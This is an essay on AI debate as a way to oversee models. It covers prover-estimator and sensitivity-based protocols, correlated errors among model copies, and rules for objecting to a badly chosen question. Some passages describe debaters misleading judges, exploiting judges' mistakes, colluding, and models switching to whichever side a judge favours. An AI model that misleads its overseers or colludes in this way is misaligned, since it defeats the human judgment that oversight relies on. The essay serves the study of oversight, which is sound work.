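Recursive debate can also fail when the decomposition is complete, because a debater who knows that an argument is wrong may be unable to find the faulty step. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She splits the numbers below it into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can quickly test that a factor exists, but finding it could take longer than the age of the universe, so he can't say which range to dispute. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It can arise without dishonesty, since an honest mistake in a long argument can be just as hard to find.

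Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the mistake. Alice is the prover, who proposes the sub-claims, and Bob is the estimator, who assigns probabilities to them:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into sub-claims.
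3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the sub-claims.
4. The system draws one combination at random using Bob's probabilities and applies the combining rule to it. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice chooses the sub-claim on which she thinks Bob is furthest from the truth, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for that sub-claim.
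6. At the last level, a human judgment replaces the random draw.

The possible rewards grow at each level, so an honest Alice who exposes Bob late in the debate gains more than she lost earlier.

Suppose Alice makes 100 sub-claims, one of them is false, and neither player can tell which. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob is off by only one percentage point and she gains almost nothing. She can win only if she knows something that Bob didn't account for in his probabilities.

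These rules also cover the two conditions for home visits. Because Bob gives probabilities for combinations, he has to state the probability that the city finds enough nurses and enough families also accept the visits. If he puts it at 0.36 after saying the plan will probably work, Alice can profit from the difference.

The method is only useful for decompositions that are stable, meaning that small errors in the sub-answers can't have a large effect on the final answer. More exactly, suppose each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The decomposition is ρ-stable if, however those errors are related,

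Pr(the combined answer is wrong) ≤ ρε.

A smaller ρ means a more stable decomposition. Its size depends on both the combining rule and the sub-answers:

| Decomposition | Errors needed to change the answer | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All of 100 claims must be true, and all are | One | 100 |
| Most of 99 papers must support a claim, and 50 do | One | 50 |
| Most papers must support a claim, and two-thirds do | About a quarter of the supporting papers | 4 |

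Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice has a stable decomposition and can answer all its parts, she can earn at least a certain amount by being honest, whatever Bob does. They also prove that if she is often wrong, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average below that amount and needs only moderately more computing power than hers. Training that reaches the right equilibrium should therefore produce an Alice who answers nearly all questions correctly. Three of the researchers found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in the first version of the main theorem.

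If Alice has only unstable arguments, she loses even when she is right. The rules can't separate true unstable arguments from false ones, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it safer to reject both.

### What the 2026 protocol improves

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler method that four of the same researchers designed later. Alice again splits the question, but she also states an answer to every sub-question. If those answers don't combine to give her original answer, she loses. Bob then calculates how sensitive the decomposition is, and Alice loses if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-question at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and they continue with that one. At the last level, a human judgment decides whether Alice's answer is right.

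If two-thirds of the papers on a topic supposedly support a claim that most of them really don't, at least a quarter of the supposed supporters must be false. Bob can pick one of them at random and have at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding an error. In general his chance is at least 1/ρ at each level, so over d levels it is at least

1/ρᵈ.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, Bob has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a wrong answer in a single run. About 190 repetitions would raise that chance to 95%. If each question has 99 parts, checking everything would take nearly a million human judgments.

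The new method works for each individual question, while the earlier one works on average over many questions. It should also make training easier, because following the rules honestly is the best strategy for each player whatever the other does, whereas Bob's best strategy in the earlier method depends on what Alice does. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can need substantially fewer human judgments if it only has access to the judgments and not to how people reach them. The new method covers the same class of problems, so it still can't handle decompositions that are too sensitive.

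### What the theorems assume

Both methods are for questions with a correct yes-or-no answer. The theorems also rest on these assumptions about the decomposition and the people at the end of it:

- Everyone accepts a combining rule before the debate starts.
- When every sub-answer is correct, the rule gives the correct answer to the question above.
- At the last level, the human judgment is by definition correct. It contains no mistakes or bias, and the same question always gets the same judgment.
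- For an honest Alice to win, there must be a sufficiently stable decomposition that she can find, and she must be able to answer all its parts.

The survey violates the second assumption. All the sub-answers are correct, but combining them gives surgery when the right answer is home visits. Li and colleagues let the combining rule reject bad decompositions, and they require that people can easily verify that the ones it accepts are sound. So a person has to notice that the survey leaves out people with dementia, and the theorems don't help with that.

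Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the correct answer in terms of a checking procedure that can consult human judgment. If the city's procedure is to compare survey scores, surgery is the correct answer by that definition, and the theorem still applies even though the city meant to ask a different question.

Under the third assumption, the officials who judge the last level cannot share the model's value error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors in human judgment among the unsolved problems, and say the safety case sketch they hope to support has many other gaps.

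Prover-estimator debate gives some protection against words that change meaning. Alice must supply each basic piece of her argument without seeing the rest of the debate, so she can't adjust it to suit the sub-claim in dispute. If one of those pieces defines "patients", the definition will be the same everywhere. But if none does, the claims about 2,000 patients and 90% of patients can use the word in different senses, and both can be true.

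Stability may also be a problem for some moral questions. Suppose the city will reject a policy if it wrongs any one of 50 groups of residents. Then ρ is 50, and an honest defender would lose under a limit of 4. Whoever sets the combining rule could lower ρ by asking instead whether the policy treats most groups fairly. That question is much easier to debate, but a policy can treat most groups fairly and still wrong the people with dementia. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling very precise arguments, such as mathematical proofs, with software that checks every step, but no such software exists for deciding whether a policy wrongs someone.

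### Can an adversarial Questioner find what is missing?

Irving and colleagues suggested that the Questioner could produce better sub-questions by competing against the Answerer instead of imitating people's sub-questions. It would be rewarded when its questions help the Checker reveal inconsistent answers, and might then find useful questions that no person would have thought of. They proposed this as a way to bring amplification closer to debate and did not test it.

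It should work well on contradictions. In the example of the 2,000 patients, the Questioner could ask how many took part in the telephone survey. The Answerer would have to say 400, which doesn't fit its claim that 90% of all patients are satisfied. Asking how likely it is that both conditions for home visits hold would expose the other mistake just as quickly.

Omissions are harder to expose, because a list of answers can be incomplete without being inconsistent. If the Answerer says only that surgery got the highest survey score, no question will produce a contradiction, since the statement is true. The Checker could help by first asking whether the survey covers everyone the projects would help. If the Answerer says yes, the Questioner can expose a contradiction, and earn a reward, by asking about people with dementia. A system could require a similar statement about whether each list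 of sub-questions is complete.

But the Answerer may reply that the survey covers everyone whose answers would make an important difference, and it sincerely believes this because of its value error. If the Questioner asks about people with dementia, the Answerer says that they couldn't take part and that this matters little. These answers are consistent with each other, so the Questioner gets no reward even though it asked exactly the right question.

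The reward could instead depend on whether a question changes the Checker's decision. When the Checker learns that home visits would bring people with dementia a benefit of 8, the total for home visits rises from 2 to 10 and overtakes surgery. This reward works even if the Questioner has the same value error, as long as it tries such questions often enough in training to learn that the Checker responds to them. It doesn't work if the Checker has the error too. For example, a Checker that multiplied the benefit to people with dementia by 0.5 would give home visits a total of 6 and still choose surgery. The reward would also encourage misleading questions that change good decisions, so the Answerer would need a chance to reply.

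## Why the opposing debater leaves the question alone

Most debates have no separate Questioner. If a question omits the best option or assumes something false, the opposing debater is best placed to object, but its task is to argue against the other side. It will object to the question only if it notices the flaw and gains by mentioning it, and neither is likely when the debater is a copy of the model that set the question.

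### What an objection earns

In their 2025 study of contested questions, Carro and colleagues measured a debater's success by the share of debates in which the judge picked its answer. To win, a debater will make the points that move the judge towards its own answer, and neither side gains from a point that doesn't affect the judge's choice.

An objection to the question usually damages both options. Let x be the damage to the rival's option in the judge's eyes, and y the damage to the debater's own. The debater's lead then grows by x − y. But the objection also takes up space, and the debaters in the 2025 study had only about 200 words per turn, for three turns. If the same words would have added c to the lead as ordinary argument, the objection is worth making only if

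x − y > c.

In the debate over missed appointments, the assumption that patients should pay added 4 points to both the deposit and the fine. Attacking it would take 4 points off each, so x and y would both be 4 and the fine's defender would gain nothing. If the attack instead took 4 points off the deposit and 3 off the fine, the fine's lead would grow by 1. But an ordinary argument against deposits might have added 2, so the defender would still leave the attack out.

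Some objections do help the debater who raises them. In the debate between the booking website and surgery, the debater defending surgery could point out that many people with dementia can't use a website. This weakens only the case for the website, but an official who is now thinking about dementia might ask why home visits aren't an option. So a debater trying to win may draw attention to a neglected group, provided that the omission hurts one side more than the other and the debater thinks of it.

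A debater that expects to lose has another reason to object to the question. Suppose the website's defender has a 10% chance of winning, but the official would choose at random if persuaded that the question was bad. A successful objection would raise the defender's chance to 50%. But the defender would have the same incentive to object to a good question, so officials would probably learn to ignore such objections unless the rules rewarded only sound ones.

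This argument applies most clearly to debaters that learned from judges' verdicts. A model that has only been told to be persuasive might still mention a flaw because it usually tries to be helpful. But some evidence suggests that such models adapt to whatever will win. Carro and colleagues let models choose which side to defend after reading a description of a judge whose views conflicted with their own. The models often switched to the side the judge would favour, but rarely switched without the description. The experiment involved no training, so winning brought them no reward.

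### How often models make the same mistakes

A debater can't raise a flaw in the question that it hasn't noticed, even if doing so would help it win. The closest evidence on such missed flaws comes from studies of how often models make the same mistakes when answering questions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. One covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one-third by chance. On the other leaderboard, which covered 349 models and mostly had ten options per question, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate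 models did too, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture.

These figures show how often two models give the same wrong answer once both are wrong. A separate measure, error consistency, shows whether they tend to be wrong on the same questions. Let c_obs be the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp the share expected if their errors were independent. Then

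k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Two models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions by chance. If they match on 91%, k is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between independence and complete overlap.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They found that leading models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, and that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. A model judge that resembles the debaters might therefore be slow to accept an objection to an assumption they all share, which would further reduce the reward for raising it.

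Both studies used models that are now well out of date. If the trend has continued, current models share more of their mistakes, but that needs checking.

### One model in three roles

Most of those comparisons were between different models. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, studied three copies of one model, GPT-5.5 Chat, which had to decide whether a text supported a claim. One copy, the sceptic, looked for contradictions and gaps; another, the advocate, accepted reasonable paraphrases and inferences; and the third, the domain expert, checked names, quantities and coverage. Each gave a verdict, read the others' arguments and could then revise its verdict.

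Ji used a correlation, φ, to measure how much two roles' errors overlapped. φ is 0 if the roles err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items.

| Dataset | Sceptic and advocate | Advocate and domain expert |
|---|---|---|
| Composed (four claims joined together) | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| HaluEval (answers to questions) | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| VitaminC (edited Wikipedia facts) | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| RAGTruth (answers based on retrieved texts) | 0.52 | 0.76 |
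| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| WiCE (claims from Wikipedia) | 0.29 | 0.93 |

If two roles are each wrong on a share e of the items, then whenever one is wrong, the other is wrong too with probability

e + φ(1 − e).

With an error rate of 20%, the sceptic would share 43% of the advocate's errors at the lowest correlation in the table and 99% at the highest. If their errors were independent, the sceptic would share 20%.

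The 0.98 is a special case because the panel accepted only about 4% of the combined claims it should have accepted on that task, so the roles mostly shared a strong tendency to reject. The low figures for WiCE and SciFact are more encouraging, because they suggest that telling a copy to be sceptical can change which errors it makes. But the advocate and the domain expert also had different instructions, and their errors overlapped heavily on every dataset.

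Rewriting the instructions had less effect. Ji tested seven alternatives on 120 new items, and 49 items were wrong under every version, including the original. The best alternative corrected seven items, all of which the original panel had declined to give a verdict on, so the new instructions made the panel readier to decide without giving it any new evidence.

### Discussions that end in a shared error

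Exchanging arguments doesn't reliably remove shared errors. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 100 multi-agent debates that ended in a wrong answer. In 65 of them, the agents reinforced one another's mistaken assumptions. In another 17, the right answer came up but wasn't selected at the final step. Because the sample included only failed debates, it doesn't show how often debates fail. The models were also small or old.

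One method in the study told an agent to oppose another agent no matter what it had said. On the text-only tests, this method did worse than a single model answering alone for all five models, with average drops of 2 to 13 percentage points. A cooperative method, in which agents compared answers and looked for consensus, did better than a single model in every case. Forced disagreement can evidently introduce errors, at least with weak models.

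Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, looked at what discussion does to independence. Three copies of a model answered a question and then spent twelve rounds reading one another's answers and revising their own. In a control condition, the copies reconsidered the question as many times without seeing the others' answers. If ρ is the correlation between the copies' correctness, they carry the weight of

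3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. After twelve rounds of discussion, three copies counted as 1.02–1.07 voters, which corresponds to a ρ of at least 0.9. Without discussion they counted as 1.70–2.10.

In shorter, three-round debates, all three copies agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than in the control condition, depending on the model. Accuracy was only about one point higher than that of a simple vote on the copies' first answers.

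### From cooperative panels to judged debate

The agents in these three studies worked together and could change their minds. Debaters with assigned sides can't change their positions, so they can't settle on the same wrong answer. The figures on failed discussions and lost independence are therefore weak evidence of how often a judge will choose the wrong option, and the earlier experiments with judges are better evidence.

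Debaters with assigned sides don't oppose each other on whether the question is a good one. Each has to accept the question to defend its answer, so both have accepted it before the debate begins.

The overlap that exists before any discussion carries over best. Ji's correlations may include some effect of discussion, because the roles had read one another's arguments before their final verdicts. The control condition in the study by Batra and colleagues avoids this, and its three copies still counted as only about two voters. That figure probably understates the overlap, because it comes only from questions on which the copies had at first disagreed, which leaves out every question on which all three started with the same mistake.

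### From factual errors to value errors

All of these measurements need an answer key, so they cover factual errors and faulty reasoning. Copies of a model sometimes make different factual errors because their outputs are partly random. For example, one copy may make a mistake in a calculation that another gets right.

Value errors are probably less random. Carro and colleagues asked four models 300 contested questions, including moral dilemmas, five times each and again in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which every model's answers stayed the same after the rewording. On these questions, each model had stable priorities. All four models, which came from three companies, put obeying the law ahead of keeping a promise whenever the two conflicted. Dropping the other 155 questions makes each model look more consistent than it was, but it doesn't explain why different models had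 the same priority. A shared priority may be the right one.

Kim and colleagues come closer to measuring shared errors of judgment. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the results with ratings they made themselves. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. How well someone fits a job depends partly on what an employer should care about, so this task resembles the city's problem more than a multiple-choice test does. Some of the correlation may come from the human ratings, though. If a person gave a good résumé an oddly low rating, every model would appear to err in the same direction.

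It seems reasonable to expect that copies of one model share value errors at least as often as factual ones. None of these studies measured that directly or tested whether a copy of the model that set a question notices what is wrong with it.

### Seeing and raising

How many flaws get raised depends both on how many a reviewer sees and on whether it has a reason to raise them. Suppose that over a year, a model sets questions containing 100 flaws that it missed. An independent reviewer sees 40 of them and raises a quarter of those, so the city hears about 10.

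Now suppose the reviewer is a copy that shares 90% of the setter's blind spots. It can't see 90 of the flaws. It sees 40% of the remaining ten, which is four, and raises one. In general, if b is the share of blind spots in common, s the share of flaws that an independent reviewer would see, and r the share of those seen that the reviewer raises, then the share that surfaces is

(1 − b)sr.

The measured correlations can replace b. If the setter and the reviewer each notice a share s of all flaws, and their misses have correlation φ, the reviewer misses a share (1 − s) + φs of the flaws the setter missed and notices the remaining (1 − φ)s. The table sets s at 40% and uses the lowest and highest correlations between Ji's sceptic and advocate, alongside the made-up 90%.

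| Reviewer | Surfaces if it raises a quarter | Surfaces if it raises everything |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 40% |
| Correlation of 0.29 | 7.1% | 28% |
| Shares 90% of blind spots | 1% | 4% |
| Correlation of 0.98 | 0.2% | 0.7% |

A copy that shares 90% of the original's blind spots and raises every flaw it sees surfaces fewer flaws than an independent reviewer who leaves three-quarters of them unmentioned. To match that reviewer, the copy could share at most 75% of the blind spots. Better incentives therefore can't do much for a reviewer that sees almost none of the flaws, and an independent reviewer may see many but have no reason to mention them.

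Adding a second debater helps little if each debater surfaces few flaws or both notice the same ones. Two independent reviewers who each surfaced 10% of the flaws would surface 19% between them. Two copies of the same model that each surfaced 1% would surface at most 2%, and less if they noticed the same flaws. A debater from another model family might share fewer blind spots with the setter.

Assuming that debaters raise a quarter of the flaws is also generous for an assigned-side debate. When a flaw damages both options equally, a debater that cares only about winning will never raise it, so r and the whole product are zero.

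### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

In 1587, the Catholic Church introduced the devil's advocate, an official assigned to argue against candidates for sainthood, according to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Research on assigning someone to argue the opposing side in ordinary groups suggests that an objection can fail even after someone has raised it.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared assigned disagreement with disagreement that appeared sincere. According to the 2018 article, a psychologist's first-person account of this research, groups of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds. One member was an accomplice who typed the same prewritten comments in every condition. Some groups believed that the accomplice sincerely disagreed with them. Others knew that the experimenter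 had asked for a devil's advocate, and were told that the advocate agreed with the assigned view, disagreed with it, or had an unknown opinion.

Afterwards, participants each listed as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced more solutions and more creative ones. None of the three kinds of devil's advocate had this effect, even when everyone knew the advocate believed the assigned position. In an earlier experiment about compensation for an injury, people who faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons why they had been right.

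The comments were identical, so the difference must come from how people listened to them. This suggests that a city official might give less thought to an objection from a debater that is only following instructions, which would make the few objections that surface less useful. The experiments don't show that a devil's advocate notices less than a sincere dissenter.

Assigned opposition works better in some other studies. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups of three divide money between two alternatives several times. Groups with a devil's advocate showed less escalation, the tendency to keep investing in a losing choice, when their members had started with different preferences. This suggests that an assigned role may work best where there is already some real disagreement, and there may be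 little between two copies of one model.

### Attacking the assumptions of a plan

A devil's advocate criticises a plan. In dialectical inquiry, someone also presents a rival plan based on different assumptions. *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (Mason, 1969) proposed this method because existing planning methods often failed to expose a plan's assumptions or suggest better ones. Dialectical inquiry sounds like a better way to find a flaw in a question than using a devil's advocate.

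The evidence is mixed on whether dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy brings out better assumptions. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) found that dialectical inquiry did, and that both methods led groups to better recommendations than seeking consensus did. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found that both methods made middle managers re-examine their own assumptions more than consensus did. But when Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a loosely defined planning task in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, the devil's advocacy groups produced the better assumptions.

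Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy worked better than relying on an expert's plan alone. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies and found that laboratory experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry. The experiments mostly used students and the field studies used practising managers, so it is hard to say which method would suit a city council.

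For the choice of question, how the methods compare may matter less than what they have in common. Baer, Dirks and Nickerson (2008), in *A Theory of Strategic Problem Formulation*, point out that both focus on solutions and the assumptions behind them, and take the formulation of the problem as given. A dialectical debate about surgery might challenge the assumption that the city can hire enough surgeons, but not the decision to compare surgery with a website. Baer and colleagues also cite a study of 33 cases in large American companies, in which 75% of the problems that went through the problem-solving process had to be reformulated. A company may discover that it formulated a problem badly when its solution fails, but the city might never find out, because surgery would shorten waits as promised.

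### Arguing for a side the model doesn't believe in

A value error can affect a debate even when the right option is among those debated. If home visits are included, one copy of the model has to defend them despite its value error.

Carro and colleagues tested whether belief affects how well models argue. Four models debated each of the 145 questions in pairs, taking each side in turn, and a weaker model judged the debates. All four were more persuasive when defending the side they had favoured beforehand. But when GPT-5-chat compared the arguments that the same model had made for each side, it rated the ones against that model's belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence.

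These results may be compatible. Across repeated debates on the same question, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing. This suggests the judge's own views mattered a good deal. If the judge's views resembled the debaters', the side a debater believed in would win more often even if it were argued no better. The copy assigned to home visits might therefore make quite a good case, and might persuade an official who cares about people with dementia more easily than it would persuade a model judge with the same value error.

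### What a role prompt can bring out

The pessimistic parts of this argument have a good reply. A model can make a value error without being ignorant of the facts. The city's model may know what untreated pain does to people with dementia and leave it out only because it seems minor. Instructing the copy to argue on behalf of people who can't fill in a questionnaire would probably get it to mention this, even if it cared about them no more than before. The official could then give the pain its proper weight.

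Some of the evidence supports this. Ji's sceptic made partly independent errors on two datasets although it was the same model as the advocate, and the debaters in the 2025 study could argue clearly for views they rejected. People may be able to do something similar with enough effort. Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* describes an exercise in which someone spends several days writing pages on why a decision is wrong, and then answers questions about it. The interviewee considers this about as close to sincere dissent as possible without a real dissenter. A model can write pages against a decision in much less time.

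In the calculation above, a role prompt that reduced the shared blind spots from 90% to 50% would let a copy see 20 of the 100 missed flaws instead of four. If the copy still raised a quarter of the flaws it saw, it would raise five.

The content of the role matters, though. An assigned-side debate gives each copy a role, but defending surgery or the website doesn't direct its attention to home visits. A general instruction to look for problems with the question is better, though the copy would still search according to its own sense of what is important. An instruction that names people with dementia should work best, but whoever writes it must already suspect that the model neglects them and may have little need for the copy to point this out.

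Researchers could measure how much a role prompt helps by planting known flaws in a set of questions and holding assigned-side debates on them with different instructions. After each debate, they could privately ask both copies what was wrong with the question. If a copy lists a flaw that it left out of the debate, it had detected the flaw but had no reason to raise it. If neither copy lists the flaw even in private, changing the reward for raising it would probably not have helped.

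## Letting debaters challenge the question

The original design of debate does not require a fixed list of answers. In the vacation example, Alice and Bob could each name any destination in the world. Irving and colleagues point out that if the judge can rank any two destinations, a debate of two statements is enough to find the best one. If Alice names anything worse, Bob can name something better and win, so Alice can win only by starting with the best destination.

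This is a serious objection to the worry about shortlists. If the city asks what to fund, the model doesn't make a shortlist, so it can't make a bad one. When one debater names surgery, the other can name home visits, and an official who compares the two fairly will choose home visits.

### Three ways to ask about the budget

Suppose again that the website (A) is worth 4, surgery (B) 7 and home visits (C) 10, and that the city could ask its question in three ways.

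If it asks "A or B?", the best possible result is surgery, with a regret of 3. The official's job is fairly easy, though, because the staff can work out the costs of both projects in advance.

If the question is "Should we fund B?", the debater assigned to "no" has to argue against surgery, and a strong objection is that home visits are a better use of the same money. But if that debater wins, the verdict is only "no". If the city then leaves the money unspent, it gets nothing and the regret is 10, much worse than if it had funded surgery. The question also doesn't specify the alternative to surgery, so the debater defending surgery will compare it with spending nothing, while the opponent will compare it with home visits.

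If the question is "What should we fund?", home visits can win, so regret can fall to zero. But the official's job is much harder, because a thousand projects form 499,500 pairs and the official has to be able to judge any of them, perhaps without reliable cost figures for either project.

| Question | How home visits can come in | What the official must compare | Regret if the official judges well |
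|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | Only as an aside | Two known projects | 3 |
| Should we fund B? | As a reason to say no | Surgery and any rival a debater names | 10 after a "no", unless another debate follows |
| What should we fund? | As an answer | Any two projects | 0, if a debater names home visits |

An open question also gives debaters more chances to benefit from the official's mistakes. Suppose surgery really is the best project, but the official would mistake any given worse project for a better one 5% of the time. With one rival on the menu, the official errs 5% of the time. With 20 worse projects to choose from, and independent mistakes, the chance that the official would wrongly prefer at least one of them is

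1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

A debater that has learned from many verdicts might become quite good at naming such projects, even if it thinks they are good. If the official's preferences form a cycle, the second debater can beat any opening answer.

Debaters may also fail to name home visits even when they are allowed to. If both are copies of the model that overlooked people with dementia, the first may open by naming surgery and the second may not think of anything better.

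### A verdict that rejects the question

Sometimes the city must use a shortlist, for example because it is allowed to fund only projects that its staff have already costed. It could still change the rules to let debaters object to the list.

A better rule for picking the winner wouldn't be enough to reveal a badly chosen question. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies a judge who announces a rule in advance and two debaters who each do whatever wins under it. In one example, two economists must each support their side with four historical cases. One has 32 cases to draw on and the other has 8, so they can make 35,960 and 70 different selections. If the judge ranks every possible selection at random, announces the ranking and favours whoever presents the higher-ranked selection, the economist with more evidence will win 99.8% of the time,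 even though the rule ignores what the cases say. But the method only chooses between two given courses of action, so even a perfect rule couldn't lead the judge to a third, such as funding home visits. Deciding whether a perfect rule exists is also NP-complete, meaning that no known method is quick in every case.

The city could instead add a third verdict. Either debater may argue that the question is bad, and if the official agrees, neither option wins. Irving and colleagues suggest something similar in the 2018 design, where the judge could punish misleading play that the opponent has exposed, even if this leaves the original question unanswered.

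The effect depends on what a rejection is worth. Suppose it counts as a draw, worth half a win, while a failed objection loses the debate. A debater has a probability p of winning on the original question, and the official would accept its objection with probability s. It gains by objecting only if

s/2 > p.

In an evenly matched debate between a fine and a deposit, each debater has a 50% chance of winning and would gain by objecting to the question only if the objection had more than a 100% chance of succeeding. Neither will object, however bad the question is. But a debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by objecting whenever the objection has more than a 20% chance of succeeding, even if the question is good.

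Irving and colleagues describe the same behaviour in Go, where a player who is behind may start a large, risky fight because a heavy loss counts the same as a narrow one. They say the risks a losing debater takes can be useful if the debater looks for subtle arguments, but harmful if it misleads the judge.

### Paying for good objections

Evenly matched debaters need a larger reward. Suppose a successful objection now counts as a full win, and a failed one costs a penalty f on top of losing. A debater gains by objecting if

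s > (p + f) / (1 + f).

The table shows how likely the official must be to accept the objection before it is worth making.

| Chance of winning on the original question | No penalty | Penalty equal to the value of a win |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 55% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

If failed objections carry no penalty, a losing debater should object to almost everything. A penalty means that every debater needs a decent case before objecting, not just the one that is losing. As a result, a debater in an even contest that has noticed a real flaw in the question will not raise it, even if it thinks it has a 70% chance of convincing the official.

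The city would find it hard to tell whether it had set the penalty correctly, because it would notice if debaters raised many bad objections but not if they raised too few good ones. Irving and colleagues point out a similar difficulty with letting debaters admit ignorance. If debaters claim ignorance too often, everyone will notice that debate has become useless, but cases in which a debater should have admitted ignorance and didn't may go unnoticed.

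In a zero-sum game, rewarding one debater for getting the question rejected also penalizes its rival, which then has a reason to defend the question. It is useful for the official to hear both sides, but one debater may end up defending a question it can see is bad. If the city rewarded both debaters for a rejection, they could both gain by rejecting every question. Irving and colleagues had a similar concern that two players both rewarded for honesty could collude.

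A less drastic approach comes from experiments with human debaters at OpenAI in 2019. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, had people argue about tricky physics problems, such as what happens to the water level when an ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. They noticed that dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters did worse when they could only attack this breakdown than when they presented their own.

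Under the rules they developed, both debaters make a positive case at the same time and may then object to particular claims or to the overall structure of the other's argument. A debater can accept an objection, which then becomes part of their own argument, or challenge it, in which case the next round can be about whether the objection is good. In the budget debate, the debater defending surgery could accept that the city should also have considered home visits. They would then be claiming that surgery is better than the website but the list was incomplete, which is true and useful to the city. Accepting an objection doesn't automatically lose the debate, so a sincere debater has less reason to resist a sound one.

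Experiments by Barnes and colleagues provide some evidence that arguing for assigned sides can expose a bad question. While constructing dishonest arguments, they discovered that several promising problems were underspecified and that a different answer to each was quite reasonable. They could act on this because they controlled the questions, whereas a debater who discovered the same thing during a debate would probably have used it to win.

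### Adding an option

The city could also let each debater add one project before the arguments begin. The official may then choose any project on the longer list, and a debater may switch to defending the one it added.

Under this rule, the website's defender has a strong reason to look for something better than surgery, because it expects to lose to surgery. If it finds home visits, it can win, and the city gains 3. Surgery's defender has less reason to look because it is already winning.

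A debater could abuse the right to add options by proposing something that sounds wonderful but that nobody can check, such as a programme that would end all waiting lists within the same budget. The city could require a cost and a source for the main claims about each addition, but a demanding requirement would favour projects that someone has already studied. Late additions would be unfair because the opponent couldn't research them. The official would also have more to compare, since adding two options to a list of two increases the number of pairs from one to six.

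### A debate about the question first

Another possibility is to hold a separate debate first about the question itself, such as whether "A or B?" is the right question for the city to ask. One debater defends the question and the other attacks it. The main debate goes ahead only if the defender wins.

Assigning a debater to attack the question deals directly with flaws that affect both options equally, such as the assumption that patients should pay. That debater gains by exposing these flaws and doesn't have to give up a chance of winning another argument to do so.

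The weakness of letting debaters challenge the question is that the attacker also gains from criticising good questions, and every question leaves something out. Suppose 10 of the city's 100 questions have serious flaws and the attacker challenges all 100. If the official upholds 80% of attacks on flawed questions and 20% of attacks on sound ones, the official will reject eight flawed questions and 18 sound ones, so only 31% of the rejected questions will be flawed. Rewriting the 18 sound questions will take the city time, and the new versions may be worse.

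Requiring the attacker to propose a better question would help, because the official could compare the two questions instead of looking for a perfect one. But the attacker might then be unable to report a flaw that it can identify but can't fix.

### The kritik

Students in competitive debate have been attacking the assumptions behind their questions for decades. In American policy debate, organisations choose a topic that teams argue about for a year. One team normally proposes a plan and the other opposes it. Debaters can instead make a kritik, an argument against something that the plan, the topic or the activity itself takes for granted. For example, Zompetti and Lain (2005), in *Kritiking as Argumentative Praxis*, note that a proposal for more American military training for Egypt implicitly treats Egypt as a legitimate nation-state.

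Many judges accept these arguments. Smith (2021), in *The Kritik-Focus Model of Debate*, reports that one team won both national college championships in 2013 with kritiks. Slow Boring's *How critical theory is radicalizing high school debate*, which strongly opposes kritiks, covers recorded semifinals and finals at a leading high school tournament from 2015 to 2023. Critical theory, the usual basis for a kritik, came up in about two-thirds of the policy debate rounds and almost half of the rounds in another format. It may have decided fewer rounds than that, since teams often open with several arguments and drop most of them later.

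A ballot from the 2012 college final, published in Wake Forest University's *Judges Ballots 2012* (2012), shows how one judge weighed such an objection. The kritik attacked the use of simple chains of cause and effect to predict catastrophes. The judge looked in the other team's final speech for a scenario that didn't depend on such reasoning or on economic rationales, found none, and voted for the kritik.

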